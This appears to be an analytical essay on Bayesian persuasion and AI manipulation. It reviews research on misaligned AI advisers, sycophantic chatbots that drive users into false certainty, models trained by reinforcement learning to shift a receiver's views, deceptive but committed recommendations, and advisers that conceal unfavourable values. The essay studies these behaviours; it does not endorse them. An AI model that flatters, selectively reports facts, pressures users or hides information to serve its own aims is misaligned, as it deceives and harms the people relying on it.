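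That makes the scheme fragile if she has other sources. A user at even odds who then reads a bad review won't buy. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a sender whose receivers have an outside source, such as a review site, and who sees only whether they act. By varying the strength of its messages and watching when the response changes, the sender can work out how informative the source is and allow for it without seeing what the receivers read. Over T rounds, its total shortfall against a sender who knew this from the start grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The result assumes that the outside source is equally informative throughout, and computing the final scheme can take exponential time.

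### How much a misaligned AI lets the user learn

The shopper gains nothing from the committed adviser. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask how much a user can gain when there are many facts to learn. The state is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1. The user guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each bit she guesses as 1, whatever its true value. For example, each bit could record whether one of n products suits her, and guessing 1 would mean buying it.

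Let p_i be the prior probability that bit i is 1. Without advice, she guesses the likelier value of each bit and expects R₀ = Σ max(p_i, 1 − p_i) correct guesses. Her expected number of mistakes is n − R₀ = Σ min(p_i, 1 − p_i). Let R be her expected score and S the AI's under a scheme that is optimal for the AI, and let P = Σ p_i be the expected number of 1s. Yachbes and Tardos prove that R is at most 3/2 times R₀. Their proof, slightly rearranged, follows.

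1. Add the two players' points for a single bit. If the bit is 0, the total is exactly 1, because either she guesses correctly or the AI gets its point. If the bit is 1, the total is at most 2. Summing over the bits gives R + S ≤ n + P.
2. The AI can always use a decoy. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows her both strings without saying which is real. Each is equally likely to be real, so she guesses 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. For bit i, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p_i)² = 2p_i − p_i², which is never less than p_i + ½ min(p_i, 1 − p_i). Summing again, the decoy earns the AI at least P + ½(n − R₀). Its optimal scheme earns at least as much, so S ≥ P + ½(n − R₀).
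3. Putting the two inequalities together, R ≤ n + P − S ≤ n − ½(n − R₀) = ½(n + R₀).
4. Guessing the likelier value is right at least half the time, so n ≤ 2R₀. Therefore R ≤ ½(2R₀ + R₀) = (3/2)R₀.

The third step means that an AI pursuing its own goal removes at most half of the mistakes the user would have made without it, which is perhaps more informative than the ratio.

This bound is an upper limit on the user's gain and does not guarantee that she gains anything, despite the word "guarantees" in the paper's title. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each bit as a separate trial and use the prosecutor's strategy on it. She can gain only a little if the bits are close to independent.

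Correlation between the bits can help her, because a message that keeps her uncertain about some bits may reveal others. In Yachbes and Tardos's six-bit example, she expects 3.1 correct guesses from the prior and as many as 3.9 under a scheme that is optimal for the AI, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. A fifth of the time, this scheme sends a message that reveals four of the six bits and leaves the other two at even odds. The AI would rather keep her in doubt about all six, but the correlations don't allow it to do so often enough. The largest possible ratio is unknown but lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

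### Several misaligned advisers

A user who consults more than one AI may do much better. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who talks to several AIs, each with its own goals. The AIs' designers commit to their policies at the same time, and the user then responds as well as she can. The main assumption is that her utility function lies close to the *convex hull* of the AIs' utility functions, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. Let u(a, y) be her utility from action a in state y, and U_i(a, y) that of AI number i. There must be non-negative weights w_i that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

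|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. None of the AIs has to be close to her on its own.

Suppose a user has to buy one of two products, only one of which suits her. She gets 1 if she buys that one and 0 otherwise. Each product's maker runs an adviser that gets the same payoff as she does, plus an extra 2 whenever she buys its maker's product. Each adviser therefore gets more when she wrongly buys its maker's product (2) than when she rightly buys the rival's (1). But whichever product she buys, the average of the two advisers' payoffs is her own payoff plus 1, so their biases cancel and the condition holds with ε = 0.

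Suppose there were an equilibrium in which she sometimes bought the wrong product. The advisers' payoffs always add up to twice hers plus 2, so their expected total would be less than 4. If either adviser, on its own, revealed which product suited her, she would always buy it and the total would be 4. At least one adviser would therefore gain by doing so, which means this could not be an equilibrium. So she buys the right product in every equilibrium.

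Collina and colleagues' general theorem follows the same reasoning. In any equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that such an AI could show her which action is best. The result holds without that condition if she evaluates all the AIs beforehand and then uses only the best one.

The argument fails when the advisers share a bias. Suppose that sometimes neither product suits her and she would do better to buy nothing. Both advisers want her to buy something, and no choice of weights cancels the commission they both earn. If they expect to split the sales, neither may want to tell her that she should buy nothing. Companies that all profit from longer use share this kind of bias, and adding more of them to the market wouldn't cancel it.

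It also fails when the advisers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty and the judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer acts as if he were the only adviser, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half of the guilty as innocent. The judge's expected utility is then 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without hearing either lawyer. A prosecutor who realised what his opponent was doing would expose it, since full disclosure would raise his payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, and the judge would get 2. So hearing both sides does not protect the judge unless the lawyers respond to each other.

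To see whether real utilities satisfy the condition, Collina and colleagues compared film ratings by 100 differently prompted language models with average human ratings. The best weighted average had a squared error 71% lower than that of the best single model. A simple average did worse than the best single model, but the theorem only requires that suitable weights exist, not that the user knows them. In a similar test on moral judgements, the error fell by about 52%, but the "human" in that test was a language model and the other models followed rewordings of its prompt. These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states. They also provide little evidence about the effect of commercial incentives, because the film-rating prompts didn't give the models any products to promote.

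### Whether a deployed model is committed

All these results assume commitment, meaning that the sender's rule stays fixed after he learns the state and the receiver knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to cases where this is roughly true, such as free trial versions of software and clinical trials that researchers must register in advance.

Collina and colleagues argue that a deployed AI model is such a case. Its weights are fixed, retraining is expensive, and users can learn how it behaves from their own and other people's experience. I find this fairly convincing as an argument that the rule stays fixed, although a company can change a model's instructions without retraining it, and users' experience from last month may then reflect a different rule. The argument that users know the rule is less convincing. Our shopper would have to know that the adviser recommends half of the unsuitable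 products, rather than a quarter or all of them, and she can't work that out by looking at the weights.

An adviser in this position would benefit from an audit, because proof that it follows its rule raises its payoff from 1 to 3. The user's payoff stays at 0. She benefits from transparency only if the published rule is better for her than the one the adviser would choose for itself.

Without commitment, the model becomes one of *cheap talk*, in which messages are free and the speaker can say anything. The prosecutor then gets no convictions, because he would call every defendant guilty and the judge would ignore him. The shopping adviser keeps some credibility, but only because of the penalty for recommending unsuitable products. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no sender can gain more in any other communication game than he does with commitment, so their model sets an upper limit on what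 a sender can gain by persuading a rational receiver, even when he can't commit. They also show that their results still hold if the sender can hide evidence, as long as he can't forge it and the receiver knows which investigation he carried out. An AI adviser would meet these conditions by citing documents that the user can check and disclosing what it had searched for.

Collina and colleagues think models without commitment, such as cheap talk, may become more relevant as AI agents remember more from one conversation to the next.

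### Language models as persuaders

Researchers have started testing language models in this role, mostly with other language models as receivers. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims taken from online debates and other sources. They measured the view of the receiver, a small Llama model, on a seven-point scale before and after the arguments. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, shifted that view by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds, compared with 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o.

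Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a model of only three billion parameters, rewarding it for shifts in the receiver's view. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The skill partly carried over to receivers it had not trained against. Its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen model.

Cheng and You see signs of Bayesian persuasion in these results, including larger gains when the receiver starts with medium or high confidence in the claim. But the gains look too large for a Bayesian receiver. Suppose a receiver reports the point on the scale nearest to its expected position. If it updates correctly, its expected position does not change on average. Rounding can shift each report by at most half a point, so the average gain from before persuasion to after cannot exceed one point. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded this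 limit with a gain of 1.27, and it moved the Mistral receiver by 1.48 with a single message. Either the evidence for the claims was better on average than the receivers had expected, or the receivers did not account for the fact that the persuader would have argued for the claim regardless. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, try to avoid the need for prior commitment by having the persuader state its rule in the conversation. A car seller, for example, might tell the buyer to assume that he calls 80% of bad cars good and is honest about the rest. The buyer can use this to work out how likely a car he praises is to be good. In 1,000 scenarios, with receivers whose prompts explained Bayesian persuasion, the receiver accepted 98% of proposals when the message included explicit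 calculations, 85% when it made the same argument in everyday language, 38% when it used ordinary rhetorical appeals, and 21% when it made a simple request.

In theory, the seller's statement should have no effect, because nothing guarantees that the 80% is true, and a seller who lied about every bad car would have the same reason to say it. The receivers seem to have treated a claim about a commitment as an actual commitment. A further test by He and colleagues suggests that the look of the calculation also mattered. Receivers apparently noticed incorrect arithmetic but cared little whether correct arithmetic was relevant. They accepted 80% of proposals with correct calculations, 75% with calculations that had no bearing on the decision, and 56% with incorrect ones.

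Twenty-five AI researchers who compared the messages preferred the Bayesian ones 63% of the time, and some said the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even when they hadn't checked them. But the researchers weren't deciding whether to accept an offer.

### Does persuasion of people work by selecting information?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations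 to a charity.

Information seems to explain much of the AI's advantage. The AI systems had instructions to persuade by providing information, and their messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

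The prosecutor gains by keeping the judge partly uninformed, whereas the AI gained by telling people more. An AI that states many facts may still act like the prosecutor by choosing only those that favour its side. But the study didn't compare one-sided information with balanced information, so we can't tell how much selection contributed. The limit on length doesn't isolate the effect of facts either, because a longer message also has more room for explanation and for answering objections. The coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims than before, without becoming significantly more persuasive.

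It is also unclear whether participants responded rationally. The debaters had picked policies they expected to be easy to argue for, so the evidence may have been better than people thought. A stronger test would have the same AI argue for a policy with some people and against it with others. If listeners were rational, knew the AI's aim and were judging a simple yes-or-no fact, they could not on average move towards the AI's side in both groups. If they did, Bayesian persuasion would be the wrong model of how the AI had persuaded them.

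A rating out of 100 doesn't show why someone came to support a policy. She may have learned something about its effects, or she may have come to want different effects. Bayesian persuasion models only the first. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly bar the sender from affecting the receiver's payoffs, so the receiver's utility function stays fixed and every change in her behaviour comes from a change in her beliefs.

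An adviser that can also change what a user wants has less reason to inform her. If the shopping adviser first shows the user the content that makes unsuitable products bother her less, she will buy without advice. The adviser can then commit to giving no advice, sell her everything and earn 6, twice the most it can earn through persuasion. The requirement that beliefs average to the prior doesn't protect her original tastes, because her beliefs haven't changed.

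## Why a fully rational human cannot be manipulated in these models

The shopper whose adviser has published its rule ends up with an unsuitable product one time in three. She knows this in advance, and on average she loses nothing by listening. Whether the adviser manipulates her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Definitions of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the existing definitions by four features, each of which causes trouble.

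- *Incentive*: the system scores better in training if it influences people. But a system may never act on an incentive, and one with random settings could behave manipulatively by fluke.
- *Intent*: the influence results from something like planning. Nobody agrees on how to measure this, but a definition without it would count accidents.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is unclear how much she must fail to know.
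- *Harm*: the influence leaves her worse off. Somebody has to judge which changes are bad, and some apparent manipulation, such as making organ donation the default, may do good.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. A recent definition for chatbots, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), also requires covert steering, towards an objective hidden from the user.

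The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophers' accounts differently, into bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. Defining manipulation as influence that doesn't engage reason at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising works, excludes almost every everyday tactic, while defining it as any non-rational influence includes dressing up for an interview. Trickery accounts define manipulation as inducing false beliefs or other faulty states, such as undeserved guilt. They don't easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not trick anyone. Defining manipulation as covert influence has the same problem, since people usually notice nagging. Pressure accounts cover these tactics by counting any penalty that someone imposes for refusing, as long as it falls short of coercion.

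A working definition that covers much of this ground is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning.

### The argument

In the persuasion models, a rational user seems to be safe from most of this. The argument runs as follows.

1. She knows the game and the AI's policy.
2. She starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly.
3. Her utility function is fixed.
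4. Free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who is deciding alone.

A fully rational human in these models is never worse off on average than she would be without the AI, and the AI cannot change what she wants. The AI's aims and methods are not hidden from her, and its messages affect her only through Bayes' rule, so they don't bypass her reasoning.

The conclusion about her wants repeats the third premise, so it isn't evidence that real AI systems leave people's preferences unchanged. The conclusion about her welfare is more substantial because it depends on a theorem.

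### Why free information cannot hurt her

Leonard Savage and I. J. Good each proved the fourth step for a person who learns facts with certainty. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence.

The shopper gains 6 from a suitable product and loses 6 from an unsuitable one. One in three products suits her, so without information she buys nothing and gets 0. She then gets a free test that passes 80% of suitable products and 20% of unsuitable ones. Out of 30 products, it passes 8 of the 10 that suit her and 4 of the 20 that don't. If she buys the 12 that pass, she gains 8 × 6 − 4 × 6 = 24, or 0.8 per product tested.

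A worse test would help her less, but no test could take her below 0, because she can always ignore the result. Let U(a | m) be her expected utility from action a after message m, and P(m) the probability of that message. Then

Σ P(m) max_a U(a | m) ≥ max_a Σ P(m) U(a | m) = max_a U(a).

The left side is her expected utility if she chooses an action after seeing the message. The middle is her expected utility if she picks one action and sticks to it whatever the message. The middle equals her expected utility without any message, because her beliefs after the various messages average to her prior.

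A graph of her best expected payoff also shows this. If she thinks a product suits her with probability μ, that payoff is the larger of 0 and 12μ − 6. The graph is flat up to μ = 1/2 and then rises, so it is convex, and spreading her beliefs out around the prior can raise her average payoff but cannot lower it.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and Schwarz's post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without them. The information must cost nothing, and receiving it must not change the facts that matter to the human's decision. She must also be sure that she will update correctly. Someone who suspects she will misread a medical test, for example, may have good reason not to take it.

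### Worse off than what?

The theorem compares listening to the AI with having no information, which is a low standard. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, the user scores a point for each product she judges correctly. Suppose she faces ten products, each of which independently suits her with probability 0.3. Without advice, she rejects all ten and expects 7 points. With honest advice, she would score 10. With an AI that aims to maximize her purchases, she still expects 7, but instead of missing three suitable products on average, she buys them along with three unsuitable ones.

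Whether the AI has harmed her depends on what its advice is compared with. She is no worse off than if it had stayed silent, but 3 points worse off than if it had advised her honestly. Recommender systems raise the same question because, as Carroll and colleagues note, their absence could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. If people are entitled to honest advice from an assistant, then a dishonest one can harm a perfectly rational user even when all four premises hold.

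This result holds only on average. Each time the shopper buys an unsuitable product on the committed adviser's recommendation, she ends up 6 points worse off than she would have been without the adviser. Her gains from the suitable products balance these losses.

### Lying and deception in equilibrium

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, gives definitions that apply to single messages, and shows that knowing the other side's policy does not rule out deception. A message is a *lie* if it has an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. It is *damaging* if another available message would have led the receiver to a better decision. It is *deceptive* if another available message would have left her beliefs closer to the truth, in the following sense. Message m is deceptive in state θ if there is a message n, after which she gives θ some probability, such that

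μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where μ(· | m) is her belief after m, p is less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives θ no chance.

Suppose the committed adviser recommends an unsuitable product. If the adviser had stayed silent, the shopper would have been certain that the product was unsuitable, but the recommendation leaves her thinking it is as likely to suit her as not. Her belief is an equal mixture of the truth and its opposite, so p is one half and the recommendation is deceptive. It is also damaging, because she buys the product. If people take "recommended" to mean "this suits you", the recommendation is also a lie. All this happens even though she knows the adviser's rule and updates perfectly. Hammond and colleagues' definition of deception left this case unclear because her belief ends up between 0 and 1.

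Sobel considers using the receiver's prior as the baseline instead, but rejects it because an adviser who withheld most of what it knew would then not be deceiving her as long as she learned a little. He also shows that lies don't always deceive, as when sellers exaggerate but everyone expects it and discounts their claims accordingly. A receiver can avoid deception entirely by ignoring all messages, but in some games she prefers an equilibrium with damaging messages because she gains more from what she learns overall than she loses.

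### A user who misunderstands her source

The argument fails more severely if the user is wrong about the AI's policy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a Bayesian user who tells a chatbot her current guess h* about a rule and asks for examples. She assumes that the examples come from the true process, but the chatbot draws them from p(d | h*), the distribution she would expect if her guess were right. The examples raise her confidence without telling her anything about the truth.

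Her belief after an example, averaged over the guesses she might make and the examples she might see, equals her belief before it. So the examples alone look just as she would expect. Only how they depend on her guesses could reveal what the chatbot is doing, and she isn't looking for that.

In their experiment, 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the hidden rule (all three numbers are even). Of those who got random even numbers as further examples, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot and 8.4% of those using one told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one explicitly prompted to be sycophantic. The theory would also predict a clear advantage for examples that contradict people's guesses, but only 14.1% of people who got these found the rule, not significantly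 more than with confirming examples. The experiment therefore supports the benefit of random examples more strongly than it supports the theory's explanation for it.

### Sycophantic chatbots and ideal Bayesians

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, seem to refute the argument outright. Their user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are, or dangerous. She starts at even odds and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Each round goes like this:

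1. She states an opinion, chosen at random with the probabilities she currently gives to the two answers.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each is reassuring with probability 3/5, but would be reassuring with probability only 2/5 if vaccines were dangerous.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and makes whichever report best supports her stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
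4. She updates her belief.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted how often the simulated human became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

The first user is *naive*, meaning she thinks the chatbot is always impartial. Each alarming report multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Her belief that they are dangerous passes 99% once she has heard twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones. With an impartial chatbot, the probability that it ever passes 99% is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, so even an honest source occasionally misleads a perfect reasoner by chance. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, it passed 99% half the time, because nothing in such a conversation depends on the truth and the user is as likely to become sure of one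 answer as of the other. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

This user applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but to a wrong description of her source. She is an ideal Bayesian in the sense of the paper's title, but she does not satisfy the first premise of the argument.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a user tells a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot that vaccines are dangerous, it reports an alarming fact unless both facts are reassuring, so it does this 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If the user says they are safe, it reports an alarming fact only when both facts are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. A naive user who assigns probability b to vaccines being dangerous therefore hears an alarming fact with probability 0.64b + 0.16(1 − b). Once b is above about 0.71, this probability exceeds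 one half, and the true facts she hears tend to push her further from the truth.

If she knew exactly how this chatbot chose its facts, the same reports would help her. When she was alarmed, an alarming fact would multiply her odds by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. A reassuring fact would divide them by 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, because the chatbot would report one only if it had no alarming fact to report.

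### How often an informed user can go wrong

An *informed* user knows how the chatbot works but not how sycophantic it is, a level given by π. She starts out treating every value of π as equally likely and learns about π and vaccines together. False certainty was much rarer for her, but with a chatbot that could invent facts, it was still significantly more common for π between 0.1 and 0.5 than for π = 0. At higher values, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped believing the chatbot. A chatbot that could only select true facts misled her more often than one that could invent facts, and for π of 0.2 or more the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them.

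The argument's premises limit how often these errors can happen. Suppose there are 20,000 conversations, half in worlds where vaccines are safe and half where they are dangerous, with π drawn each time from the user's own prior. Each conversation stops if she becomes 99% sure of danger. Since her beliefs are correct on average, she is right in at least 99% of the conversations that stop. Only 10,000 worlds are dangerous, so she can be right at most 10,000 times. She is therefore wrong in at most 10,000/99, or about 101, of the 10,000 safe worlds, which is 1 in 99.

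If vaccines are safe, her odds that they are dangerous form a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present one. A non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99. This limit holds however long the conversation lasts and whatever strategy the chatbot uses, as long as her prior describes that strategy correctly. If she already gives the falsehood a probability of 80%, her odds start at 4 and the limit rises to 4 in 99.

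The simulations fit this. Chandra and colleagues plot the informed user's rates on an axis that ends at 1.5%, while the naive user's rates peak at 50%.

The rate can still exceed 1 in 99 at a particular level of sycophancy, because the limit applies only to the average over her prior. With eleven equally likely levels, the limit would allow a rate of 1 in 9 at one level if the rate at all the others were zero. She must treat each report as coming from a mixture of chatbots, so she is too suspicious of an impartial one and too trusting of a moderately sycophantic one. If every chatbot she could meet were moderately sycophantic, her uniform prior would be wrong, and the second premise would fail.

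Averaged over her prior, the informed user does at least as well by listening to the chatbot as by ignoring it, even if listening leads to a higher rate of false certainty. A user who never talks to a chatbot stays at 50% on whether vaccines are safe. She never becomes 99% sure of anything false, but she also never learns that they are safe.

Real users may be much less protected. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chat transcripts show that they suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but became more delusional anyway. An ideal informed user would have discounted what the chatbot said. We can't tell from two cases whether the men failed to do this or started with very different priors.

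### Framing and vague beliefs

Some manipulation exploits incorrect updating in someone who knows all the relevant facts. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who wants a patient to decline a treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do. She declines, but would have accepted if he had said the latter. Both statements carry the same information, so someone who updates correctly would respond to both in the same way.

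*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible rules for making decisions, Good's theorem also fails for people who have no precise probabilities to update. For example, suppose a user can bet on a fair coin toss, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails, for an average gain of 0.5. She has no idea whether some unrelated claim is true, so she allows it any probability from 0 to 1. An AI truthfully tells her that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. She now has to allow heads any probability from 0 to 1 too. If she judges bets by the worst probability she allows, she refuses this one and gives up the average gain. She would also have refused if the AI had told her the opposite.

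### Other people's reactions, and pressure

The theorem is about someone who decides alone. Suppose a user wants to sell her laptop to a dealer, and neither of them knows whether it has a hidden fault, which is as likely as not. A sound laptop is worth 8 to her and 10 to the dealer, and a faulty one is worth 0 to her and 2 to the dealer. The laptop is therefore worth 4 to her and 6 to the dealer on average, so they agree on a price of 5.

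Now an AI assistant tells her the laptop's true condition, and the dealer knows she has been told. She won't sell a sound laptop for less than 8, and the dealer won't pay 8 for a laptop worth 6 to him on average. So he assumes that any laptop she offers for less is faulty, and pays 1. She now expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 1 = 4.5, down from 5. Free and accurate information has made her worse off, and ignoring it wouldn't help unless she could prove to the dealer that she had ignored it.

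An AI can also do more than inform. Suppose the user of a companion app values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening on the app at 2. The app is committed to deleting a shared history that she values at 2 if she goes out. Going out is now worth only 1, so she stays in. The threat leaves her worse off by 1, even though she understood everything and reasoned perfectly. This may well be manipulation on a pressure account, and rationality doesn't protect her from it. Rationality helps only against threats that the app would have no reason to carry out.

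### Manipulation by good arguments

In Gorin's most radical example, nobody reasons badly. Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James stands to inherit his money, so he finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them to Jacques. Jacques is convinced and kills himself. Gorin holds that James manipulated Jacques, even though James gave him only arguments that Jacques could assess for himself.

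One can reply that James is wicked without being manipulative, or that Jacques's view of life was itself unreasonable. But if Gorin is right, even a fully rational person can be manipulated, because whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's reasons. Jacques could have known about the inheritance and still found the arguments sound. The four premises protect a person's interests as she sees them, but they cannot guarantee that the influencer cares about those interests.

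Each kind of manipulation therefore requires something different to go wrong:

| Kind of manipulation | What must fail |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy or selected facts that the user takes for impartial evidence | Her knowledge of the AI's policy |
| Framing and other uses of biases | Correct updating |
| Frequent delusion in a user who knows the AI's possible policies | A prior that matches the AIs she meets |
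| Content that changes her tastes | Fixed utility |
| Threats, nagging, or information to which others react | The assumption that she decides alone and the AI only informs her |
| Deception under a policy she knows | None, but she loses only in comparison with more honest advice |
| Sound arguments given for bad motives | None |

Telling users how a system works can fix the first of these failures. But it does little for users whose tastes the system has already changed, or for users who give in to a threat they fully understand.

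## Models of people who can be misled

A user who knows an adviser's policy can allow for the adviser's motives, but people often don't know the policy. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, gives the example of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst. Blodget kept recommending an internet company's shares as they fell from $22.69 to below $5, even though he disparaged them in emails to colleagues. Investors who knew how he chose his ratings would have discounted them. Economists have several models of people who don't make this adjustment, and each drops a different assumption from the argument that a fully rational user cannot be manipulated.

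### Too few steps of reasoning

Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais, then landed in Normandy. The success of this deception is hard to explain with equilibrium theory, because when two sides have opposed interests and sending a message takes no effort or resources, the receiver should ignore it. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains such deception by assuming that some players reason only to a limited level, while others are fully strategic and allow for this. The model drops the assumption that everyone knows the other side's policy.

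Suppose a shop's pricing agent announces whether tonight's price will rise or fall, but can then do either. The agent wins if a customer buys just before a cut or waits just before a rise, and otherwise the customer wins. Of the customers, 60% believe the announcement, 20% assume the opposite, and 20% are strategic. The agent does best by always lying, which beats the believers but loses to everyone else, including the strategic customers, who work out that it lies.

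Now suppose only 45% of customers are believers, 15% assume the opposite of what the agent says, and 40% are strategic. An agent that always lied would lose more often than it won, and one that always told the truth would do even worse. Because enough customers are strategic, the agent lies half the time in equilibrium, and believers win as often as anyone else.

Habitual distrust does not protect customers, because an agent that mostly met customers who assumed the opposite of what it said would mislead them by telling the truth. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His fleeing enemy takes them for a bluff and chooses that road.

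### Neglecting what the other side knows

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, model people who correctly predict how often others act in a certain way, but underrate how far those actions depend on private information. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the neglect. After seeing action a, a person gives state t the probability

P(t | a) = [(1 − χ) σ(a | t)/σ̄(a) + χ] p(t),

where p(t) is her prior, σ(a | t) is how often the other side takes the action in that state, and σ̄(a) is how often it does so overall. At χ = 0 this is Bayes' rule, and at χ = 1 she learns nothing from the action. She still knows the AI's average behaviour, but no longer its policy.

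In Eyster and Rabin's example, a used car is equally likely to be worth $3,000 or nothing to a buyer, and the price is $1,000. A good car is worth $2,000 to the seller, so he agrees to sell only bad ones. A buyer with neglect χ thinks a car he agrees to sell is good with probability χ/2, and so worth $1,500χ on average. If χ is above two thirds, she buys a worthless car.

### An adviser that leaves things out

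Eyster and Rabin also analyse a game in which one side can conceal information but cannot lie. In a version with an AI adviser, a buyer's loss grows with her neglect.

Suppose an online marketplace's adviser describes second-hand goods and earns a percentage of the sale price. Each item is worth between 0 and 100 to any buyer, with all values equally likely. The adviser knows the value and can either prove it or leave it out. Several buyers with the same neglect χ compete for each item, so the winner pays what she thinks it is worth.

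1. Suppose the adviser hides every value below some cutoff c. The hidden items are worth c/2 on average. A buyer who ignored the adviser's motive completely would value them at 50, the average for all items. With neglect χ, she pays 50χ + (1 − χ)c/2.
2. The adviser hides a value whenever the item would sell for more that way. An item exactly at the cutoff must therefore sell for the same price either way, so c = 50χ + (1 − χ)c/2. This gives c = 100χ/(1 + χ).
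3. She pays c for each hidden item and overpays by c/2 on average. A fraction c/100 of items are hidden, so her average loss over all items is c²/200, or 50(χ/(1 + χ))².

| Neglect χ | Adviser hides values below | Average loss on a hidden item | Average loss over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

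Without neglect, the adviser can't profit from hiding anything. Buyers would value a hidden item at the average of everything hidden, so the adviser would reveal the best of these items, then the best of the rest, and so on. When neglect is slight (χ = 0.1), the average loss is only 0.4.

With no adviser, buyers would pay 50 for every item and break even, because their gains on items worth more than 50 would offset their losses on items worth less. At χ = 1, the adviser reveals the value of every item worth more than 50 and hides the value of the rest, so buyers no longer get bargains. They know more about the goods than they would without the adviser, but they lose money.

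Eyster and Rabin reanalyse a 1989 experiment that had almost this design. Sellers could reveal or conceal an object's value before an auction, and they concealed 85 of 240 values. The concealed objects were worth 31 cents on average, but the average winning bid was 39 cents. Among people who had already played more than ten rounds, the averages were 23 and 27 cents, so experience reduced the overpayment without removing it.

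About half of the bidders behaved roughly as complete neglect would predict. The others bid even more, but people also overbid in auctions where they have nothing to infer from others' behaviour, so neglect is only part of the explanation. Eyster and Rabin also found an exception in data on mock juries, where members of three-person juries erred in the opposite direction from what the model predicts.

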